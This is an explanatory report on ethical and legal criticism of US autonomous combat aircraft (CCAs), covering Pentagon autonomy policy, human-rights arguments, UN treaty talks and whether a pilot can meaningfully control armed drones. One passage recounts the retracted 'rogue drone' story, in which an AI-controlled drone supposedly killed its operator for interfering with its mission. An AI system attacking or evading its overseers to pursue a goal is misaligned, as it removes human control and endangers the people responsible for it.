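# Human rights groups' and ethicists' criticism of autonomous combat aircraft

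## The aircraft, their critics and the US policy that governs them

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), also called loyal wingmen, are uncrewed, armed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly with its crewed fighters. A person gives a CCA broad instructions and its software handles the details. Since about 2012, human rights groups and scholars of military ethics have argued against autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. They object that a machine should not decide to kill, that a person watching several fast machines may not really control any of them, and that an unlawful strike might leave nobody to hold responsible. Almost all of this criticism concerns autonomous weapons in general. How far it applies to CCAs depends mostly on how their targets are chosen, and US officials have disclosed little about that.

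### What the pilot orders and what the software does

In October 2026 the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had controlled a CCA in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot issued high-level directives, which software on board the uncrewed jet interpreted and carried out in real time, flying maneuvers and performing simulated combat tasks. The pilot's role is usually compared to that of a quarterback, who calls the play and leaves others to run it. A typical order might send the CCA ahead to search a block of sky, with the software working out the route, speed and spacing. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22s will be the first aircraft to control CCAs from the air.

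The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, lists the targeting tasks that software may perform while a person still picks the target. Software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile in. These tasks make up most of an air battle, but the Air Force has released few details about how much of this work the current CCAs do on their own.

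There are two official or near-official descriptions of how the aircraft release weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the current aircraft fly with a good deal of autonomy but that a human pilot flying with them still oversees the use of force. An Air Force release on a missile test, quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), said that earlier flights with inert weapons had served partly to ensure that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform."

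So a person is giving commands, at least in testing. "Oversees" could still mean that the pilot approves every shot, approves an attack on a group of aircraft and leaves the individual shots to the software, or watches and can call an attack off. People in the field call the approving role "in the loop" and the watching role "on the loop". These public descriptions do not establish which role a CCA pilot will have in combat, what the cockpit display will show before a launch, or what the aircraft will do with a half-finished attack if jamming cuts the radio link.

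### The program in late 2026

The Air Force has ordered two designs into production under the program's first phase, Increment 1: the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. (The Y marks a prototype, and press reports often drop it.) In July 2026, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, Fury launched a missile at a simulated target beyond line of sight. At the end of November, Vengeance fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Both shots tested the release of a weapon and could not show how well either aircraft tells an enemy from a friend or an airliner.

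A jet that carries its missiles in an internal bay shows up less on radar. Rogoway expects CCAs to operate at the leading edge of combat, which is also where an enemy will try hardest to jam the links used to control them.

Work with crewed aircraft is at an earlier stage. Fury had flown alongside F-35s by mid-September 2026, but Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of teaming (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). A week later, Vengeance was flying with Air Force fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*), and the Air Force was planning to take CCAs into a large exercise, Emerald Flag. The F-22 flight came in October.

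The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000. In spring 2026 it asked for nearly $1 billion for the first purchases. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary until January 2025, used to say each aircraft would cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or very roughly $25 million to $30 million. Increment 2 aircraft may differ considerably in appearance and price.

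Pentagon policy categorizes a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous according to who selects the target. Reports on the program use "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" more loosely, often to describe flying. An uncrewed jet that takes off, navigates and lands by itself has flown autonomously, but this does not affect its category as a weapon.

### Three categories and one aircraft

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person can watch and stop before unacceptable damage occurs.

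The directive's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of target does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of aircraft.

If a CCA flying ahead of an F-22 detects four enemy aircraft and the pilot marks them as targets, the software decides which to attack first and when to shoot. The CCA is then working as a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot has selected a specific group, even though the pilot never approved each launch. If the order is instead to attack any enemy bomber found in a given area, it specifies a class of targets, and the software has to decide which objects belong to that class and which of them to engage. The same aircraft, with the same code and missiles, is then an autonomous weapon. If the pilot can watch and call off the attack, it is an operator-supervised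 autonomous weapon.

Horowitz imagines a nearly identical case, in which a second-generation CCA in an active war zone is authorized to target adversary bombers and launches missiles once it has identified them. He thinks US policy could permit this after testing, because a commander would have authorized both the use of force and the aircraft's mission.

The line between the two settings is less firm than the definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The operator selected the formation, but the software would now be judging which tanks had belonged to it. The same question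 applies to a flight of aircraft, which can scatter far faster than a column of tanks.

The same article gives an example closer to the CCA program: Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. The drones were therefore being run as semi-autonomous weapons by choice, although they had the technical means to act alone. Critics can fairly point out that reversing such a choice is much easier than rebuilding an aircraft.

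### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have examined it. An approved weapon needs a new review after any large change to its algorithms or intended targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

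Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review unless they are intended to have an autonomous mode. A CCA built only for the four-aircraft order would therefore be exempt, but one built for both orders would need the review.

Some supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980 and has an automatic mode for attacks too numerous for a person to handle. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment) in local defense of bases or of platforms with people on board, when an attack is urgent or overwhelming. Another clause covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles. If a CCA escorting an F-22 shot down incoming missiles under the pilot's supervision, it would be defending a platform with a person on board. The exemption extends to "networked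 defense", so the weapon need not be on the platform it protects. On a plain reading, the Air Force could field that mode without the senior review. An enemy fighter is a harder case because it is equipment with a person inside, which the exemption does not address.

The public record does not show which path the CCAs took. The directive calls for a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon falls under an exemption, so either an approval or such a record should exist for aircraft already in production. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" almost three years later. Congress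 gets more information than the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists a yearly report to the defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver.

### What the directive does not forbid

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, though many people, some of them in the Pentagon, have believed that it does. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and he called the new version "not a major policy change." In his 2025 article he added that the directive places no limits on research, prototyping or experimentation. The senior review begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development, so an experimental CCA could test an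 autonomous attack mode without that review.

He also wrote that the directive never uses the words "human in the loop", and that he and his colleagues left them out on purpose. Their standard, "appropriate human judgment", requires an informed human decision before force is used, and a commander can make that decision well before the aircraft meets its target. The US government has opposed the critics' standard, "meaningful human control", arguing that many existing guided weapons would fail it.

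In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09 in support. The directive does not require this. The statement may well describe current practice, but practice can change without an amendment to the policy.

### An overdue revision

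That policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version remains the only one that outsiders can assess. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because the law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of making one.

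The memorandum only hints at what the update will contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for AI that people can monitor and correct. The first of these worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) argued that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trick poorly tested systems into causing them. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to require by law that humans make the decision to use force.

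In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the senior review into law and require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of how a system chose its targets. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described a more limited House version and reported that passage was uncertain as of that summer.

### The critics and what they have said about US aircraft

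Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of nongovernmental organizations launched in 2013, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch helped found it, and had published an early call for a ban in November 2012, the same month the Pentagon issued its original directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks and, like Horowitz, observed that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

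Two scholars work somewhat apart from the campaign. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and has since written at length about how autonomous weapons could fail. Heather Roff, a philosopher who studies the ethics of military technology, has worked on what human control of a weapon would have to involve.

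Critics have seldom singled out a particular US aircraft, and the cases where they have vary widely in their relevance to CCAs. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and longtime opponent of autonomous weapons, criticized a December 2020 flight in which an AI program ran the radar of a U-2 while a human pilot flew the plane. The U-2 is an unarmed spy plane, so his concern was where such work might lead.

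In 2023 Stop Killer Robots responded to a story about a "rogue drone". Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, had told a London conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its own operator for interfering with its mission. He soon explained that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The Air Force had run no such simulation, so the story is not evidence of how any aircraft behaves.

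Human Rights Watch has come closest to criticizing the CCA directly. In August 2023 *The New York Times* reported on the Air Force's plans for robot wingmen and on the Valkyrie, an experimental drone the service was using to develop them. Mary Wareham, then advocacy director of the organization's arms division, told the paper that letting sensors rather than people take human life would cross a moral line. Her objection would apply fully to a CCA that hunted bombers on its own, but much less clearly to one that attacked four aircraft a pilot had marked.

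## Whether a machine may decide to kill

Mary Wareham objects on moral grounds. Human Rights Watch also argues that software cannot obey the law of war, and Scharre and Roff have written about the wars that autonomous weapons might start or prolong. How much each argument counts against a CCA depends heavily on whether the aircraft is shooting at an incoming missile, an enemy fighter with a pilot on board, or a radar site with a crew inside. Attacks on radar sites may be some way off, but *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes future war scenarios in which swarms of uncrewed aircraft hit enemy defenses first.

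Machines have probably already killed people whom no human picked out. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, by a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area and AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said. An order to attack any enemy bomber in a given block of sky would also leave the machine to identify targets in an area people chose, though it describes the target far more narrowly.

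### The legal argument

The law of war permits attacks only on military targets (distinction) and forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that both duties require human judgment. Fighters often shed their uniforms, so telling them from civilians means inferring their intentions from small cues in behavior. Weighing civilian deaths against a military gain also takes judgment, because programmers can't foresee every situation. The report argues that software lacks this judgment and the emotional and cultural understanding needed to read people's behavior, so its killings would be unlawful and would therefore also violate the right to life.

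As evidence, Human Rights Watch cites software that already helps armies find targets. Some of it locates people by their phones, although cell-tower data gives only a rough position and cannot show who is holding the phone. Other tools look for people who resemble known fighters. These programs only produce recommendations, but an autonomous weapon would rely on the same processes with nobody checking the result. The group concludes only that compliance "seems unlikely". This is a forecast about technology, and AI has improved quickly since April 2025. Most of the group's examples come from policing, protests and ground combat.

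Little of this applies to an incoming missile. It has no intentions to interpret, and over open water its wreckage would probably hurt nobody. Human Rights Watch itself describes missile defenses such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as limited in their targets, area and duration of use. These systems can still misidentify targets. Scharre notes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, even though people were in the loop both times.

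A crewed enemy fighter and its pilot are both lawful targets. The software therefore only has to tell whether an aircraft is an enemy jet, a friendly one or an airliner, without judging whether the pilot is a combatant, and computers may come to do that better than people. Human judgment still matters in unusual cases. A damaged aircraft may be trying to surrender, and the law protects aircrew parachuting from a plane in distress.

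The legal argument is strongest for an attack on the radar site. Civilian technicians may work there, families may live next door, and the radar's military value changes during the battle. If the site is fixed, officers can weigh all this before takeoff. But if the radar is on a truck that later moves into the courtyard of an apartment block, a CCA with orders to destroy any radar of that type would be attacking a place that nobody had assessed.

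People get these decisions wrong too, and the US government has argued for years that machines could help. In a 2020 statement to the UN talks in Geneva, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the United States said a principal challenge was working out how to get humanitarian benefits from the technology. It cited a guiding principle of the talks that such technology can help armies comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch concedes that a machine would not shoot out of fear or anger. Nobody has published error rates for an aircraft like the CCA, so the claim that it would make fewer mistakes than a pilot is untested. A low average error rate could still hide a serious problem, because a flaw in shared software might appear in every aircraft in the fleet on the same day.

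### The dignity argument

Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon would violate human dignity even if it never hit the wrong target. The group reasons that every person has inherent worth, and that whether a killing respects that worth depends on how someone reached the decision as well as on the outcome. Whoever decides must understand what a life is worth and what its loss means. Software is not a moral agent, has never suffered, and feels none of the reluctance to kill that restrains most people. It compares sensor readings with patterns that developers set or trained long before the attack, which reduces the person it kills to data points. The late Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur whom Human Rights Watch quotes, wrote that "a human being somewhere" has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost.

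The argument against letting a machine decide to kill does not apply to shooting down a missile, which kills nobody. It applies equally to attacks on a fighter pilot and on a radar crew, even when no civilians are nearby, because a lawful shot at a lone fighter over the Pacific still kills a person.

The dignity objection can also apply to ordinary air combat. A human pilot who fires from long range sees a symbol on a display and knows nothing about the person in the other cockpit. Some passages in *A Hazard to Human Rights* suggest that dignity requires treating each target as a unique individual, a standard that most long-range missile shots fail, whether a person or a machine takes them. Heyns's version is easier to meet. A pilot who marks four enemy aircraft has decided to use lethal force and can bear the moral burden of that decision. A commander who authorizes attacks on any bomber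 in an area for the next hour has arguably done the same, although without knowing whether anyone will die.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. He still defends the intuition that something is wrong with letting them do so. Air combat far from civilians seems a good candidate for such a domain.

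### Wars that start more easily and are harder to stop

A weapon could obey the law in every engagement and still make war more likely. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, proposes that people ask whether current practice is leading to a more violent future instead of asking how to make weapons comply with the law.

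Critics argue that governments have less reason to hold back when they can attack without risking their own pilots. They warn that rivals who fear falling behind will give machines more decisions and cut corners on testing. When the opposing systems meet, they may react to each other in ways that neither side planned and faster than anyone can intervene, and the fighting could spread before leaders understand what started it.

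The Air Force's own reasoning gives some support to the opening step, since Copp lists lower risk to pilots among the attractions of uncrewed aircraft. Scharre has written most about the later steps. He argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition over AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He still thought that the perception of a race could push countries into fielding unsafe systems, and that faster warfare could be harder to control and to end.

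Scharre's best-known comparison is with the stock market, where trading programs have reacted to one another and set off "flash crashes" within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. In a *Foreign Policy* article that CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre noted that battlefields have no circuit breakers, and he called the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war". No such war has happened, so the case rests on analogy. His March 2026 essay adds examples from cyberwarfare. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards kept it from causing collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, with better testing, and writes that autonomy is not "inherently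 illegal or unethical".

Roff (2015) goes much further, arguing in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality* that even a clear case of self-defense against an unjust aggressor would not justify going to war with autonomous weapons, partly because their use would damage the chances of a peaceful settlement. A prediction about how enemies will behave is weak support for such a strong claim, which a country under invasion is unlikely to accept.

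The escalation argument is weaker when a CCA shoots down an incoming missile, because the other side has already attacked. It holds up for crewed fighters and radar sites, and may be stronger in empty airspace, where commanders could send uncrewed jets on patrols they would consider too dangerous for a pilot, close to a rival's aircraft and far from any witness. If a CCA there mistakenly shot down a crewed fighter, no civilian would be hurt, but two governments might have only hours to decide whether they were at war. A strike on a radar site would hit enemy territory and could look like the start of a larger attack.

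Uncrewed aircraft could also calm some crises, because a government can accept the loss of an empty jet more easily than the death of a pilot. Scharre doubts this would hold for a whole war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he said that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. The agreement would not restrict the weapons themselves, but for CCAs patrolling near a rival's aircraft, it may be more useful than a rule about who approves each shot.

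### Picking targets as strategy

Roff (2014) argues in *The Strategic Robot Problem* that the debate overlooks how militaries choose targets. Critics and defenders both concentrate on whether a robot can tell a soldier from a civilian, but militaries do not attack everything they identify as a lawful target. Staff officers begin with what the commander wants to achieve, work out which enemy forces or facilities stand in the way, and draw up a list of targets. Roff calls this work "inherently strategic" and argues that handing it to a machine undermines the chain of command and leaves the people in it with nothing to do.

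The radar site shows what she means. Even if software identified it perfectly, destroying it might be a mistake because intelligence officers are learning from its signals or diplomats are close to a ceasefire. An incoming missile hardly raises the problem, since the decision to defend against it is easy. The fighter is in between, because shooting it down is routine in open war but could be the most important decision of the week in a standoff.

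Scharre gives a Cold War example of this kind of judgment. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five incoming American missiles and reasoned that a real attack would involve many more. He concluded, correctly, that the system was broken. Scharre asks what an AI would have done. Petrov's reasoning depended on knowing how the United States would fight a nuclear war, and no improvement in the sensor would have given him that knowledge.

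Roff's problem affects CCAs less than it first appears to, because a person has chosen the targets when a pilot marks four aircraft or a commander puts enemy bombers on the list. The problem would arise in full only if software decided which targets would help win the campaign. Such software is more likely to run at a headquarters than on the jet, so her warning may apply better to the planning programs that send CCAs out than to the aircraft.

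### Kendall's case for arming the software

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the front seat of Vista, an experimental F-16, while AI flew it against a human pilot in another F-16. The jets flew at more than 550 miles an hour and came within 1,000 feet of each other. Copp, who covered the flight for the Associated Press, reports that Kendall said afterward he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Kendall also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. He said of the technology in general, "It's a security risk not to have it."

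The flight was good evidence that AI can handle a fighter in close combat, and some versions were already beating human pilots. But it provided little evidence about decisions to kill, because everyone involved knew who the opponent was, and the software did not have to pick an enemy out of a crowded sky or decide whether a target was worth attacking.

Two months later Kendall made a different argument, this time about the CCA program. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), he said that US weapons must comply with the laws of war and added, "I think we know how to impose them on our systems." He worried that adversaries, mainly China according to the article, "won't be bothered by this at all" and would relax their limits further as the fighting got harder.

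If he is right, restraint might endanger American pilots, which is a serious reason to build the aircraft. It does not rebut the dignity argument, which concerns how a person may be killed whatever the enemy does, and it partly confirms Scharre's fear that each side will loosen its rules because it expects the other to. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch has answered the more general argument that others will build these weapons if the United States does not. She pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Other states made those treaties over the objections of major powers, which she said eventually came to follow the norms. The record is more mixed, since the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

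### "Maximum lethality" and a new command

Coyle spoke in 2026 to the news site Common Dreams, which published her comments in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. That day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told a House hearing on the 2027 budget that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. Coyle's sharpest criticism was a response to other recent remarks by Hegseth, who advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". She said that a sole focus on maximum lethality was "inherently incompatible with civilian protection" and called for safeguards on distinction and proportionality. The article does not quote her on the merits of the command, and she did not mention CCAs.

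Her criticism is still relevant to them, because rules of engagement would help determine whether a CCA pilot marks individual aircraft as targets or sends the jet to search for targets. A defense secretary who regards such rules as an obstacle could loosen them.

### What the proposed treaty would do to a CCA

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, but would ban only some of them. *A Hazard to Human Rights* proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit systems that by their nature operate without such control, and systems that target people. All other systems would need operators who understand them, predictable and reliable technology that a person can interrupt, and limits on where, for how long and against what types of target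 they are used.

A CCA attacking four aircraft that its pilot had marked would probably fall outside the treaty's main rules, because a person selected the targets. A CCA that shot down incoming missiles on its own would be covered by the treaty but most likely permitted, much like Phalanx.

A CCA that hunts bombers is the difficult case. Human Rights Watch explains its proposed ban on targeting people in terms of profiles such as weight, heat and sound, which describe a human body. A bomber's radar signature describes a machine, so on a natural reading the ban would not cover an attack on it, even though the crew would die. The dignity argument does not distinguish between targeting people and targeting the machines they are in, and the campaign would have to decide whether its treaty should. If the ban does not apply, whether the treaty would allow the attack depends on human control. A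 CCA with a small search area, a short time limit and a working radio link might be under enough control, but the same aircraft might not be if its link were jammed and it had hours of fuel left.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. This approach suits an aircraft whose category can change with its orders.

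### The votes of 2026

States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum in Geneva that works by consensus. At the start of September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to adopt a draft text as it stood or a stronger one. Days later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In late October, 163 states backed a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. An earlier one, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), had passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, so support was broad but not growing.

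The CCW review conference of 16 to 21 November was supposed to turn that support into negotiations, which seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed. Midway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

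Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the final night. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol became a plan for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and blames both powers in the headline. But in the article's details, Russia makes the last objections, and the United States mainly helps weaken earlier drafts.

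Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia, among others, oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. At that month's session in Geneva, US representatives again declined to accept fixed thresholds for human control that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. They could do so without American consent, as others did for landmines, but the treaty would not bind the US Air Force unless the United States joined.

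## Whether one pilot can meaningfully control several armed aircraft

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty based on "meaningful human control", so it matters what that phrase requires of a CCA's pilot. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, gave the fullest early answer in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at the CCW talks. The paper covers autonomous weapons in general and does not discuss loyal wingmen.

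Critics start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" just because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. For collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), the worry is mostly about the second, since the Air Force describes a pilot giving the orders.

### What control requires

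Roff and Moyes want the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. By that standard, a CCA should do what its pilot expects, fail gradually when something breaks, and be able to show why it tagged an object as a target. They add that designers should build the controls for a practical user rather than an ideal one in a laboratory. For a CCA, that user may be a fighter pilot turning hard to escape a missile.

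The user also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works, and the place where it will operate. For instance, a CCA pilot would have to know whether airliners are flying nearby.

Meaningful control also depends on timing. A person must start the attack while the information behind it is still current, and someone or something must be able to intervene before it goes wrong. Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process might intervene when a weapon works faster than people can. They write that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days.

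The last condition is that identifiable people must be accountable for what they start and for failing to step in. Roff and Moyes do not say how much of each condition is enough, and they call that a political choice.

Roff and Moyes's most concrete rule is that each "attack", a unit in the law of war, needs its own human order and legal judgment at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next by itself. A general who approves a week of air operations has not met this standard. One attack can include several shots at several targets, though, and they concede that nobody has settled how far apart the targets may be or how long the attack may last. Shooting at four bombers in formation would plausibly count as one attack, but shooting at four that a CCA finds one at a time, over two hours and 300 miles, probably would not.

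### The Pentagon's rival standard

The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. CNAS (2023) called it a centerpiece of the US position at the UN and noted that the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 did not change it. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Human Rights Watch criticized the revision for missing an opportunity to clarify the phrase.

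In practice, the two standards have many of the same requirements. The Department of Defense directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, feedback on the system's status, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot keep within its commander's limits must end the engagement or request the operator's input.

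The Pentagon's directive would let a commander authorize the whole two-hour bomber hunt in advance, but under Roff and Moyes's rule the CCA would need a new order before each new attack. Strikes that the critics' standard would permit and the Pentagon's would forbid are harder to find, and the clearest cases are procedural. A CCA under close control in a small area might meet all of Roff and Moyes's conditions and still break Pentagon policy, because it had an autonomous mode and had not gone through the senior review.

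Roff now thinks the gap between the two standards is small. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she says they are "essentially saying the same thing". She reasons partly from the US military's law-of-war manual, which places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons. She also insists that control always meant the rules and procedures people set up around a weapon, not pressing a button for every shot. This need not be a permissive view. Her December 2016 paper comparing the standards is subtitled "The Necessary Limits on Autonomous Weapons", as listed in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*.

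The example in her essay is an autonomous combat aircraft, much like a CCA, that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, picks a missile, fires it and flies home. Roff thinks such an aircraft could be permissible under either standard. Her view fits the 2016 rule if the whole flight counts as one attack that a person ordered. Critics who cite the 2016 paper against CCAs need to address this reading, since Roff co-wrote the paper.

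Frank Kendall further blurred the distinction between the critics' standard and the directive's. Talking about CCAs in July 2024, he told Breaking Defense that US policy was "to have meaningful human control of the application of force", which is the critics' wording, not the directive's. He added that the policy left "a lot of gray space" about how certain a person must be that something is a threat before committing a weapon, and how confident that the shot will not kill civilians. Neither the critics' standard nor the directive's sets a numerical threshold for either judgment.

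The Senate committee's draft defense bill would slightly reduce the ambiguity about human control. As Liang describes it, systems would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and the Pentagon would record near misses as well as failures. Liang mentions no limit on how many aircraft one person may supervise.

### Too little time and too much data

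Christian Enemark, a scholar of military ethics at the University of Southampton, criticizes loyal wingmen directly in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025). He begins with a point in their favor. A pilot flying near a drone has a shorter radio link to it than an operator on another continent, which makes the link harder for an enemy to jam. Signals also arrive a few seconds sooner, which may be enough to divert a missile when a civilian enters the target area.

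For Enemark, control means having time to override the software before it does harm. The pilot needs time to check that a target tagged as legitimate really is, or that an estimate of the likely damage makes sense, and may not have it in combat. If a drone rapidly sends over a list of targets, the pilot may miss that one of them is a civilian aircraft. Enemark notes that the director of Boeing's wingman program acknowledged the risk of information overload.

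How well one pilot can control armed aircraft depends heavily on how many there are. Enemark cites Kendall's plan for up to five drones per fighter. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, found past proposals ranging from three to eight and could not establish how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

Overload also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The bias is partly due to laziness, but a pilot who can no longer follow the fight may also feel there is no choice except to trust the software. Enemark regards such trust as forced and therefore false. A pilot who trusts the software for this reason is still formally in charge but no longer contributes anything.

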